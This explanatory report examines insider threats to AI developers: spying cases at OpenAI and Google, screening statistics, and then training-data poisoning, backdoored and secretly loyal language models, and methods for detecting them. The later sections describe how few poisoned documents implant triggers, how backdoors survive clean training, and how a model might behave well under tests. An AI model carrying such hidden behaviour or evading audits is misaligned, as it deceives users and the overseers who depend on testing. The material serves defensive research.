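An infiltrator can take valuable know-how without copying a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on model weights to the know-how used to build models. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(12/8)) in a year, so a developer that obtained a year's worth of a rival's insights could train an equally good model with little more than a third of the computation. This would be especially useful to a country that has trouble buying chips.

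Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The thief still needs chips, data and capable engineers to use the method. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because other developers discover them independently.

RAND found little connection between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. A full training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, but someone can explain a valuable trick in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Google published the transformer in 2017, but a company that made a similar discovery today might try to keep it secret.

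Software that monitors files would miss such a conversation. An hour of speech takes up only about 54 kilobytes as text, so a cap on outbound traffic would not stop a transcript or a set of research notes. If someone records the conversation on a memory card and carries it out of the building, nothing crosses the company's network.

The study drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, and it lists 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights. Participants rated approaches through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. They were also concerned about loyal employees who say too much at conferences or social events. For these reasons, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider cyber controls insufficient by themselves. The findings are expert judgements and don't measure how often such leaks occur.

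### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. He had previously worked at Meta, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026). American prosecutors accuse him of secretly recording conversations in a room where OpenAI's executives met. He has pleaded not guilty, and the law presumes him innocent.

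The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) is the prosecution's first public account. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

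The company's security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Prosecutors also allege that he planted a second device on 5 October, five days after staff found the first. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* includes an image from that day's camera footage, which the department says shows him planting the device. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

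Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge does not require proof that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors have not charged him with either. Officials nevertheless presented the arrest as a matter of national security from the start. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

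In later filings, prosecutors allege that Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder, listen live through a browser and encrypt the memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Investigators also reported finding dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). At least one involved representatives of a foreign government. An AI system had transcribed some of the recordings, and Alfozan had allegedly sorted the transcripts by date and content. If prosecutors are right about the number of recordings, OpenAI probably failed to notice some of the recording before it found the device.

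The alleged Saudi connections became central to the argument over bail. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used WhatsApp to discuss Saudi AI projects with a member of the royal family and was also in touch with the communications ministry. Focal News quotes a message from May 2026 in which the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which often means complete agreement online. The royal's message could be part of an effort to recruit a spy, but it would also be a normal thing to write to an engineer the kingdom hoped to hire.

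Prosecutors also said that Alfozan had planned to leave the country, according to Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). They described one-way tickets to Riyadh for him, his wife and his son on 12 October, three days after the FBI arrested him. His wife and son left without him. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to prosecutors, the Saudi government booked the flights and a Saudi military official arranged another after a cancellation.

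On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover the entire bond. Tse asked whether the offer would still stand if he set the bond at $10 million, and compared it to a blank cheque.

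The consulate's offer to pay bail is better evidence of a flight risk than of spying. Saudi diplomats have also paid bail for citizens in ordinary criminal cases. One of them, a student in Oregon charged over a fatal hit-and-run, cut off his ankle monitor and disappeared in 2017.

Tse changed his decision on 24 November and approved release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. Alfozan had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he was to pay $500,000 himself and three long-standing friends would guarantee the rest, so the bond no longer depended on the consulate.

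His lawyer, David Rizk, had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) also gives the government's reply that the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was over. Prosecutors may find more evidence later, but Tse had to decide based on what they had already shown him.

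The government asked the court on 25 November to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's Saudi connections still gave him a reason to flee. His lawyer responded that he was complying with every condition and was not a flight risk. The court scheduled a hearing on the request for 3 December. The trial is due to begin in January, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage.

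| Alleged sign | Type | Who could see it at the time | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder behind the television | Physical | Anyone who searched the room | Someone else put it there |
| Repeated visits to the area | Behavioural | OpenAI, through its cameras | He was passing by or meeting a colleague |
| Second device on 5 October | Physical | OpenAI, through its cameras | The footage shows something else |
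| Questions about building a recorder | Digital | The chatbot's provider | A hobby project |
| Recordings and sorted transcripts | Digital | Whoever had access to his files | Someone else made or stored them |
| Messages to Saudi officials | Behavioural | The people in the conversation | He was looking for work at home |
| One-way tickets to Riyadh | Behavioural | The airline and whoever booked | The family was moving back |

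These explanations are illustrations, not claims by the defence. Several would have to be true at once for all the evidence to be innocent. But before investigators searched Alfozan's accounts and devices, OpenAI could have seen only a few of the signs, and none of those pointed to Saudi Arabia.

The recorder was by far the clearest sign. A device that only saves sound to a card emits no radio signal, so a scanner for transmitters can miss it and staff may have to search the furniture by hand. Live listening, which prosecutors say Alfozan also researched, would require a transmission that a scanner could detect.

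### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer also known as Leon Ding, involved documents and took much longer to detect. Google used software to look for confidential files leaving its network. According to prosecutors, Ding copied text from the company's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, so the monitoring software encountered new documents instead of the originals.

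He began uploading files in May 2022 and uploaded more than 1,000 over the following year. They described the chips and software Google uses to link thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training AI. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company in China, and he did not tell Google about either role.

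Google first noticed Ding uploading files in December 2023, when he uploaded more while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as a record of his work, which was plausible because departing employees often keep samples of their work. He also signed a statement that he had deleted the files.

Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of an AI company. Staff then searched his earlier network activity and found the uploads from 2022. Camera footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China, which made it look as if he was at work. Ding had already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

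The evidence that exposed him had therefore been for about 19 months in logs that nobody had a reason to examine. Only a fact from outside the company, his appearance at the investor event, made the uploads look like theft. A badge record by itself had even helped him, because it falsely placed him in the office.

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and ten for each theft count. His lawyer had argued that Google left the documents open to thousands of employees and so had not treated them as secrets. The jury rejected this defence, but such wide access helps explain why nobody noticed him, because one more employee opening a document that thousands may open isn't suspicious.

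A theft is economic espionage only if the thief intends it to benefit a foreign government or knows that it will. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai government, in which he wrote about helping China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. The application is evidence of who he expected the theft to benefit, but it doesn't establish that Chinese intelligence recruited him or told him what to take.

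### The indictment over transfers to Iran

In February 2026, a federal grand jury in California indicted three engineers (a married couple and the wife's sister) for allegedly stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and sending some of the material to Iran. The alleged secrets concerned the security of phone processors, so the case is relevant more for its methods than for any loss of AI technology. All three are presumed innocent, and prosecutors did not charge them with working for the Iranian government.

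According to the indictment, the sisters moved Google files to channels on an outside messaging service. Google's security systems detected the wife's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then signed a statement saying she had not shared confidential information outside Google.

Prosecutors say the defendants also photographed computer screens. The night before the couple travelled to Iran in December 2023, the wife allegedly took about 24 pictures of her husband's work screen, which displayed another company's secrets. The pictures were then opened in Iran on a device linked to her. Software that tracks file transfers can't detect someone photographing a screen. His employer's logs might show only that he had opened documents he was entitled to read.

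If the allegations are true, Google's monitoring worked as intended in August 2023, but the theft continued by another method at another employer. Google couldn't see what happened on the second company's computers, and the second company may not have known about Google's alert. Companies have good reason to be cautious about sharing such warnings, because a mistaken one could follow an innocent engineer from job to job.

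### Why most alarms are false

A developer could combine signs such as odd log-ins, undeclared travel and unusual downloads into a screen that flags suspicious employees. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are infiltrators. Its screen flags 90% of the infiltrators and 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the screen is probably much more accurate than any real one could be.

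| | Number of staff | Share flagged | Expected number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltrators | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Everyone else | 4,995 | 1% | about 50 |
| Total | 5,000 | | about 54 |

Of the approximately 54 people flagged, 4.5, or roughly 8%, are infiltrators, and the rest are innocent. The screen is accurate for any one person, but innocent employees outnumber infiltrators by 999 to one, so even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than true ones. If the company had no infiltrators, the screen would still flag 50 people.

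The US National Research Council found the same problem with lie detectors in its 2003 report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people.

A second check can help greatly if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the company gives the 54 flagged employees another equally accurate test, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. About four infiltrators would fail both tests, along with an average of half an innocent person, so almost 90% of those who failed both would be infiltrators. But real errors are often related. An employee whose mother is ill in another country may travel suddenly, log in at strange hours and send money abroad. All three alarms would have the same innocent cause, and counting them separately would make the case look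 much stronger than it is.

The base rate matters less for evidence that innocent people almost never produce. A recorder hidden behind a television is therefore much stronger evidence than a one-way flight, which many engineers book. A company learns more by looking for a few strong signs than by adding up many weak ones. Developers have too few confirmed cases to properly measure how accurate a screen for infiltrators is, so a vendor's claim of 90% accuracy would deserve considerable doubt.

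An employee's personal relationships can also raise suspicion. Even a true report that an employee is close to someone with ties to a foreign intelligence service would not show that the employee had disclosed anything.

### Screening by nationality

Some people in security want to scrutinise employees from rival states more closely or exclude them from the most sensitive work. Their best argument is that a government can threaten relatives who live under its control and prosecute its own citizens when they return home. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires citizens to support state intelligence work. A loyal engineer with parents in Shanghai may therefore face pressure that a colleague with parents in Ohio would not.

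The invented company can illustrate how much nationality might help. Suppose that 1,000 of its 5,000 staff come from the country of concern, as do four of its five infiltrators. If the company screened only that group, it would expect to catch 3.6 infiltrators and wrongly flag about ten people. About 27% of flagged employees would be infiltrators, up from 8% when screening all staff. But the company would miss 1.4 infiltrators on average, instead of 0.5.

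The gain depends on the rival state continuing to use its own citizens. Once it knew about the policy, it could recruit people of other nationalities. If only one of the five infiltrators came from the screened group, the screen would have a 90% chance of catching that person and would again raise about ten false alarms. The share of flagged people who were infiltrators would fall back to 8%, and the other four infiltrators would not be screened at all.

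States already recruit citizens of other countries, so a policy that focused on a state's own nationals would miss some of the people who help it. The jury found that Abouammo, a dual citizen of the United States and Lebanon, was a Saudi agent at Twitter. Christina Chapman, an American in Arizona, ran a house full of laptops that helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies, and a court sentenced her in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison.

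The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and aimed to counter economic espionage, is the main recent test of concentrating on one country. It prosecuted people rather than screening employees, so it offers only indirect evidence about hiring. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* compiled a database of 77 cases and 148 defendants. About 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the law on economic espionage and trade secrets. Many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed links to Chinese institutions.

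Several of those cases failed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after his first trial ended without a verdict. When the department closed the programme, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had not found that prejudice motivated the cases, but acknowledged that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

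Defenders of the initiative can point to convictions, including Xu Yanjun's, which show that Chinese economic espionage was a real problem. But investigators built the case against Xu by tracing his approach to one company, so it doesn't show that they needed to pay special attention to researchers of Chinese origin.

The initiative also discouraged people who had not been accused of anything. *Caught in the crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, in which 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and having thought about leaving doesn't mean someone will leave. The paper also reports more departures among Chinese-born scientists after 2018, although the pandemic and better opportunities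 in China could account for part of the increase.

Excluding researchers educated in China would slow American AI companies and could send skilled people to their competitors. In 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States, according to MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent. A famous precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California whom American officials suspected of communist sympathies in 1950. After five years of restrictions, he left for China, where he led the development of its missiles.

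U.S. federal law generally bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, with an exception for some national-security jobs. But under U.S. export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as exporting it to that person's country. A company may therefore have to ask about nationality for certain projects, even if it never uses the answer to judge loyalty.

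The main alternative is to limit everyone's access. The central principle for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is compartmentalization, or dividing sensitive knowledge so that each person gets only the part their job requires. By Nevo's arithmetic, cutting the number of people who share a secret from 50 to five would raise its chance of staying secret from 36% to about 90%. Limiting access doesn't require guessing which employee is disloyal, and it also protects against careless ones.

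Limiting access also makes infiltrators easier to notice. When only five people have a reason to open a document, a sixth who tries stands out, and the company gets fewer false alarms. The limits have to apply to rooms as well as files. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in OpenAI's executive conference room, yet prosecutors say he planted a recorder there. A locked door, regular searches and a ban on personal devices would have made this harder for any employee.

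Researchers would lose time and ideas under this protection, since many advances come from hearing what colleagues are working on. RAND's third level of protection for insights includes formally classifying information and running a programme against insider threats, both of which an ordinary company could manage. The top two levels could include shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and restrictions on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, which a company can lock away without stopping its researchers from talking to each other.

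Limits on access also do little about someone who needs the secret to do their job. A company may have stronger grounds to vet those few people individually, asking about such things as undisclosed employers, unexplained payments and threats against family. It can ask citizens and foreigners the same questions. It can also promise that employees who report a threat will get help and keep their jobs, which gives people under pressure a reason to come forward.

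## How would tampering with a model's training be noticed?

An infiltrator with the right access could change what a model learns instead of copying the model. An outsider can attempt this by planting text on the public web for the developer to collect. Defenders are fairly good at spotting crude damage and altered files, but much worse at finding a behaviour that a model learned from poisoned data and rarely shows.

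### Why learned behaviour is harder to check than code

Ordinary software consists of instructions that people can read. If someone adds a malicious line, a colleague can compare the new version with the old one, see what changed and look up who changed it. Even if the line is well disguised, it is in a specific place in the code.

A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, so nobody can read through them and tell what the model will do. A change in the weights is not suspicious in itself, because training changes them at every step. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag an altered line of code, but poisoned data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

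Testing a model from outside can miss tampering, because there are too many possible prompts to try. Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a specific three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all. For a five-word trigger, it would take about ten billion years. Defenders have better methods than trying every sequence, but they can't count on finding a trigger by chance.

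### From crude damage to secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne rank attacks on a model by sophistication. Sabotage is at the crude end, and routine performance tests should reveal it. Direct tampering with the weights is also fairly easy to spot. Weights set to zero are visible, and adding random noise makes the model suddenly worse than its last checkpoint.

Political bias is a little subtler. A model biased towards the Chinese Communist Party will give biased answers whenever someone asks about relevant subjects, so evaluators can find the bias by asking many questions. They may still disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and may struggle to trace the bias to particular training data.

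Testing may miss a backdoor because its trigger never comes up. A secret loyalty could be even harder to find, because a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

Testing is more likely to reveal tampering when the tampering makes the model misbehave often. An evaluator who holds 500 test conversations has a 99% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once if it occurs in one conversation out of 100, but a 0.5% chance if it occurs in one out of 100,000.

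This ranking applies to attacks on the model itself. An attacker could also put bugs or inefficiencies into the training software, which would slow the developer down without leaving anything odd in the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne don't analyze such attacks, though they consider them quite plausible in an intense race between the United States and China.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

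The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Larger models generally received more clean text, as they would in practice.

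The model was trained to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have been 260 million tokens for that model.

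Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. They used poisoned examples to make models obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This matters for infiltration because developers usually keep fine-tuning data private. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also check it less carefully than text from the web.

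The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could subvert a frontier model. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than writing subtly flawed code for one kind of customer, and users would quickly notice gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and more training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour. They also put the poisoned text directly into the training data, whereas an outside attacker would need the developer to collect it and no filter to remove it.

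*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) directly tested whether planted behaviour survives later training on clean data. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, in this case by typing commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appeared.

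The backdoor survived. When 0.1% of the original text was poisoned, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts containing one kind of trigger and 10.5% of those containing another. It never issued the command on a standard set of prompts without a trigger.

However, 0.1% of that text amounted to about half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. They ran this test only once, with the less effective trigger, so the figure is uncertain. Their work confirms that a harmful backdoor can survive clean training, but it doesn't show that a few hundred documents are enough to create one.

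The effect also grew with model size. With the more effective trigger, it rose from 13.1% of prompts at 600 million weights to 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Their concern is reasonable, but three small models are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

### Checks on data, code and checkpoints

A developer can look for tampering at several points between collecting the data and releasing the model.

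| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data records and fingerprints | Changes to stored data | Text that contained poison when the developer collected it |
| Signed code and checkpoints | Altered or swapped files | Bad behaviour in a model that staff approved |
| Loss compared with forecast | Large or sudden damage | Backdoors and slight damage |
| Capability tests compared with forecast | A clear loss of ability | Backdoors and small losses |
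| Behavioural audits | Political bias and other frequent behaviour | Behaviour with an unknown trigger |
| Inspection of weights and activations | Some backdoors, especially familiar kinds | Unfamiliar backdoors in very large models |

The first check starts with a provenance record of where each piece of data came from, when the company collected it and what staff did to it afterwards. For AI-written text, the record should identify the model. The company also computes a digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters a single character. If an insider slips extra examples into a dataset before training, the fingerprints no longer match. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite and a rule that more than one person must approve any change.

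Matching fingerprints show only that the data has not changed since it was fingerprinted. Pliny the Liberator's text was already in public code repositories when DeepSeek collected it, so fingerprints would not have flagged it. Provenance records could still have helped DeepSeek trace the text later and look for more from the same source.

To catch poisoned documents in the training data, a developer needs extraordinarily accurate filters that examine the content. If a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who wanted 250 to get through would have to plant about 250,000. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, which Banerjee and Aarne use as their example, those documents would still make up less than 0.001% of the data. The filter must also let clean text through, because wrongly rejecting just 1% of it would lose the developer about a trillion tokens of useful material.

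Attackers can adapt to filters as well. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called *Phantom Transfer*, in which an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne advise companies to keep their filters secret and divide the work among separate teams. They also suggest occasionally planting known bad samples, because if one gets through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

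A digital signature on code or a checkpoint combines the file's fingerprint with a secret key, so that others can verify who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. The company can then check that the training code is the version its reviewers approved, and that the model on its servers is the one it tested. These checks would reveal if an attacker had trained a poisoned copy of the model elsewhere and swapped it for the real one.

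Signatures are less useful during training, because the weights are supposed to change and there is no approved version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save a full record of every step, but acknowledge that storage is a problem. For a one-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 100,000 terabytes. An auditor could instead repeat part of the run, although training rarely gives exactly the same result twice.

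A valid signature also doesn't show what the model has learned. If the training data contained a backdoor, the company would sign the resulting checkpoint like any other.

### Comparing a model with its forecast

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. It normally falls along a fairly smooth curve during training, and developers can forecast that curve from smaller runs. If someone damages the weights, loss should jump above the forecast. Banerjee and Aarne argue that this should expose crude tampering, but they did not test it.

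A backdoor can easily escape this check because so little of the data is poisoned. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Even if the loss on each poisoned token were higher by ten, a very large increase, the average loss would rise by only 0.000016, and ordinary variation between batches of text would hide the change.

A developer can forecast a new model's scores on capability tests from those of its smaller predecessors and investigate if the results fall short. This should catch an attack that makes a coding model much worse at programming. But on a test with 1,000 questions, a model that usually gets 80% right will often score two points higher or lower by chance, so an attack that lowered its score by one point would probably go unnoticed. The forecast may also be wrong by more than one point.

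Such tests may not reveal backdoors. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

### When one team hides a behaviour and another looks for it

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by giving them a model whose secret the researchers already know. In 2025, a group led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. *AuditBench* (2026), which introduces a wider set of models for comparing audit methods, recounts that three of the four teams found it. The team that failed could only send the model prompts, while the others could also examine its weights and training data. The result is therefore more encouraging for a developer auditing its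 own model than for a customer who can only prompt it. However, all four teams knew there was something to find, which a real auditor usually doesn't.

Tampering is harder to notice when a model favours one person and shows it only in rare circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action. They did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not.

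The researchers then audited the models through conversation alone, using five techniques and five levels of prior knowledge. Every technique failed when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and even when the auditor knew the circumstances that brought out the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the techniques succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the technique and the model.

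The audits also produced false alarms. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations before it had received any loyalty training. An auditor therefore needs to compare a suspect model with a clean one, and compare how the suspect model treats different politicians.

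Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the top rating, and five of those were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, three got the top rating, and one of those was poisoned. A sample of 100 would contain about 12 poisoned conversations at the higher level and three at the lower, so in both cases the model gave fewer than half of them the top rating. But a single correct warning could be enough to start an investigation.

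These results come from small samples, and the audit was not blind because the same two researchers built and audited the models. Each technique was tried 30 times, so even one that never detected the tampering could have a true success rate of almost 10%. The poison was also far more concentrated than in the work on web text, where it made up 0.00016% of the data and a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain none.

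### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest test of methods for inspecting the model itself was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched in 2019 to detect backdoors, which it called "trojans". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights. Research teams used some of them to develop trojan detectors, then submitted the detectors to NIST. NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen, using machines without internet access.

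The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Weight analysis, one of the two methods teams mostly used, looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and trojaned models without running them. It is fast and often worked well. One such detector scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds of the competition, covering images, text and simulated environments. In a sixth round, on detecting objects in pictures, it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

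Weight analysis worked best on small models and when there were many similar examples to learn from. A frontier developer, however, has one enormous new model and no collection of clean and tampered copies to compare it with. Some teams made the method work with fewer examples, but its performance still tended to fall as models grew.

The other method, trigger reconstruction, uses software to search for an input that reliably makes the model misbehave. A short pattern that does so may be a trigger. This method takes much more computation, but it was arguably the programme's most successful approach. It scored 0.93 in the object-detection round where weight analysis failed.

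A variation called BAIT, which looks for the planted response instead of the trigger, scored a perfect 1.00 on language models. The trojans in that round made a model produce a fixed piece of text, and training had linked the words of that text so closely that the first one made the rest very likely. BAIT tries each possible first word and checks whether an unusually predictable sequence follows.

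That perfect score came from a test set of only 12 models. The method also depends on finding a fixed response, which a coding model that wrote a different subtle flaw for each customer would not have.

The programme's evaluators also tried the best language-model detectors on 12 other models, whose trojans worked less reliably. The results of four detectors that had perfect scores in the original test varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker trojans had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so they are not always harder to find. But an attacker may not need a backdoor that works every time, especially if millions of people use the model.

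Reese and colleagues report that false positives, in which a detector flags a clean model, remained a problem throughout the programme. A model can learn a misleading shortcut by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and the shortcut may then work much like a trigger. The researchers call such flaws "natural trojans". In one image model that nobody had tampered with, accuracy at recognising military facilities changed sharply for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. Finding something that acts like a trigger is therefore not enough to show that someone planted it.

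TrojAI researchers also inspected activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They trained probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in these numbers, to recognise when a trojan was active. The probes scored 0.998 on average when the model had learned to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, which a real defender would not.

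Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting trojans in today's largest language models remains unsolved, because the models accept too many possible inputs and attackers can use triggers as subtle as an abstract idea. Removing a known trojan is also unreliable, so a company may be better off returning to a clean checkpoint.

Since a tampered model may pass every inspection, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend watching what it does after release and limiting what it can do alone. Hu and colleagues favour the same approach for agents. However well the attacker hides the trigger, the agent must issue the malicious command, and another program can block it. This works best when the harmful act is conspicuous. It works less well for a small security flaw in a long piece of code, which looks much like the mistakes that models and people ordinarily make.

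### Would a state want to subvert a model?

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of a model's integrity, and they imagine a Chinese operation against a coding model. An intelligence agency now has to find or plant flaws in one piece of software after another, but if a handful of AI models write most new code, subverting one of them could give it access to thousands of companies and government offices at once.

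This story is set in 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at top American technology companies. It cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool and reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. Cherny is not a typical programmer, but as AI writes more code, coding models become a more attractive target for tampering.

For now, stealing a model looks more attractive to an attacker than tampering with its training. A thief who copies a model's weights can run them immediately and see that they work. Someone who poisons public data may wait months for the next model and still not know whether the developer used the data. A subverted model could also harm the attacker's own country, because companies there might use it and criminals might discover the flaws the attacker planted.

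Banerjee and Aarne argue that criminals can earn more from stealing weights or from ransomware than from altering a model's behaviour. A state has other motives, and may accept a long delay and an uncertain result to gain access to a rival's military systems.

Most publicly known cases involve the theft or copying of information. This fits the view that attackers gain more from theft than from tampering, but subtle tampering is also less likely to be discovered.

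A state can also combine a break-in with data poisoning. In Banerjee and Aarne's story, operatives break into the company and study its data filters, then write poisoned text that will get past them. A developer that discovers a theft of its filtering code therefore has good reason to re-examine the data it has collected since the theft.

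## How can sabotage be told apart from an internal failure?

Sabotage of a training run can pass for an ordinary fault, because large runs break down several times a day by accident. Anyone who suspects sabotage therefore has to know what accidental failures look like to tell whether a given failure differs from them.

### How often training fails by accident

Meta published unusually detailed figures on 54 days of training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The run used 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, which work so closely together that one failure can halt them all. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faults in the GPUs themselves caused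 30.1% of the unexpected stops and faults in their memory another 17.2%, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

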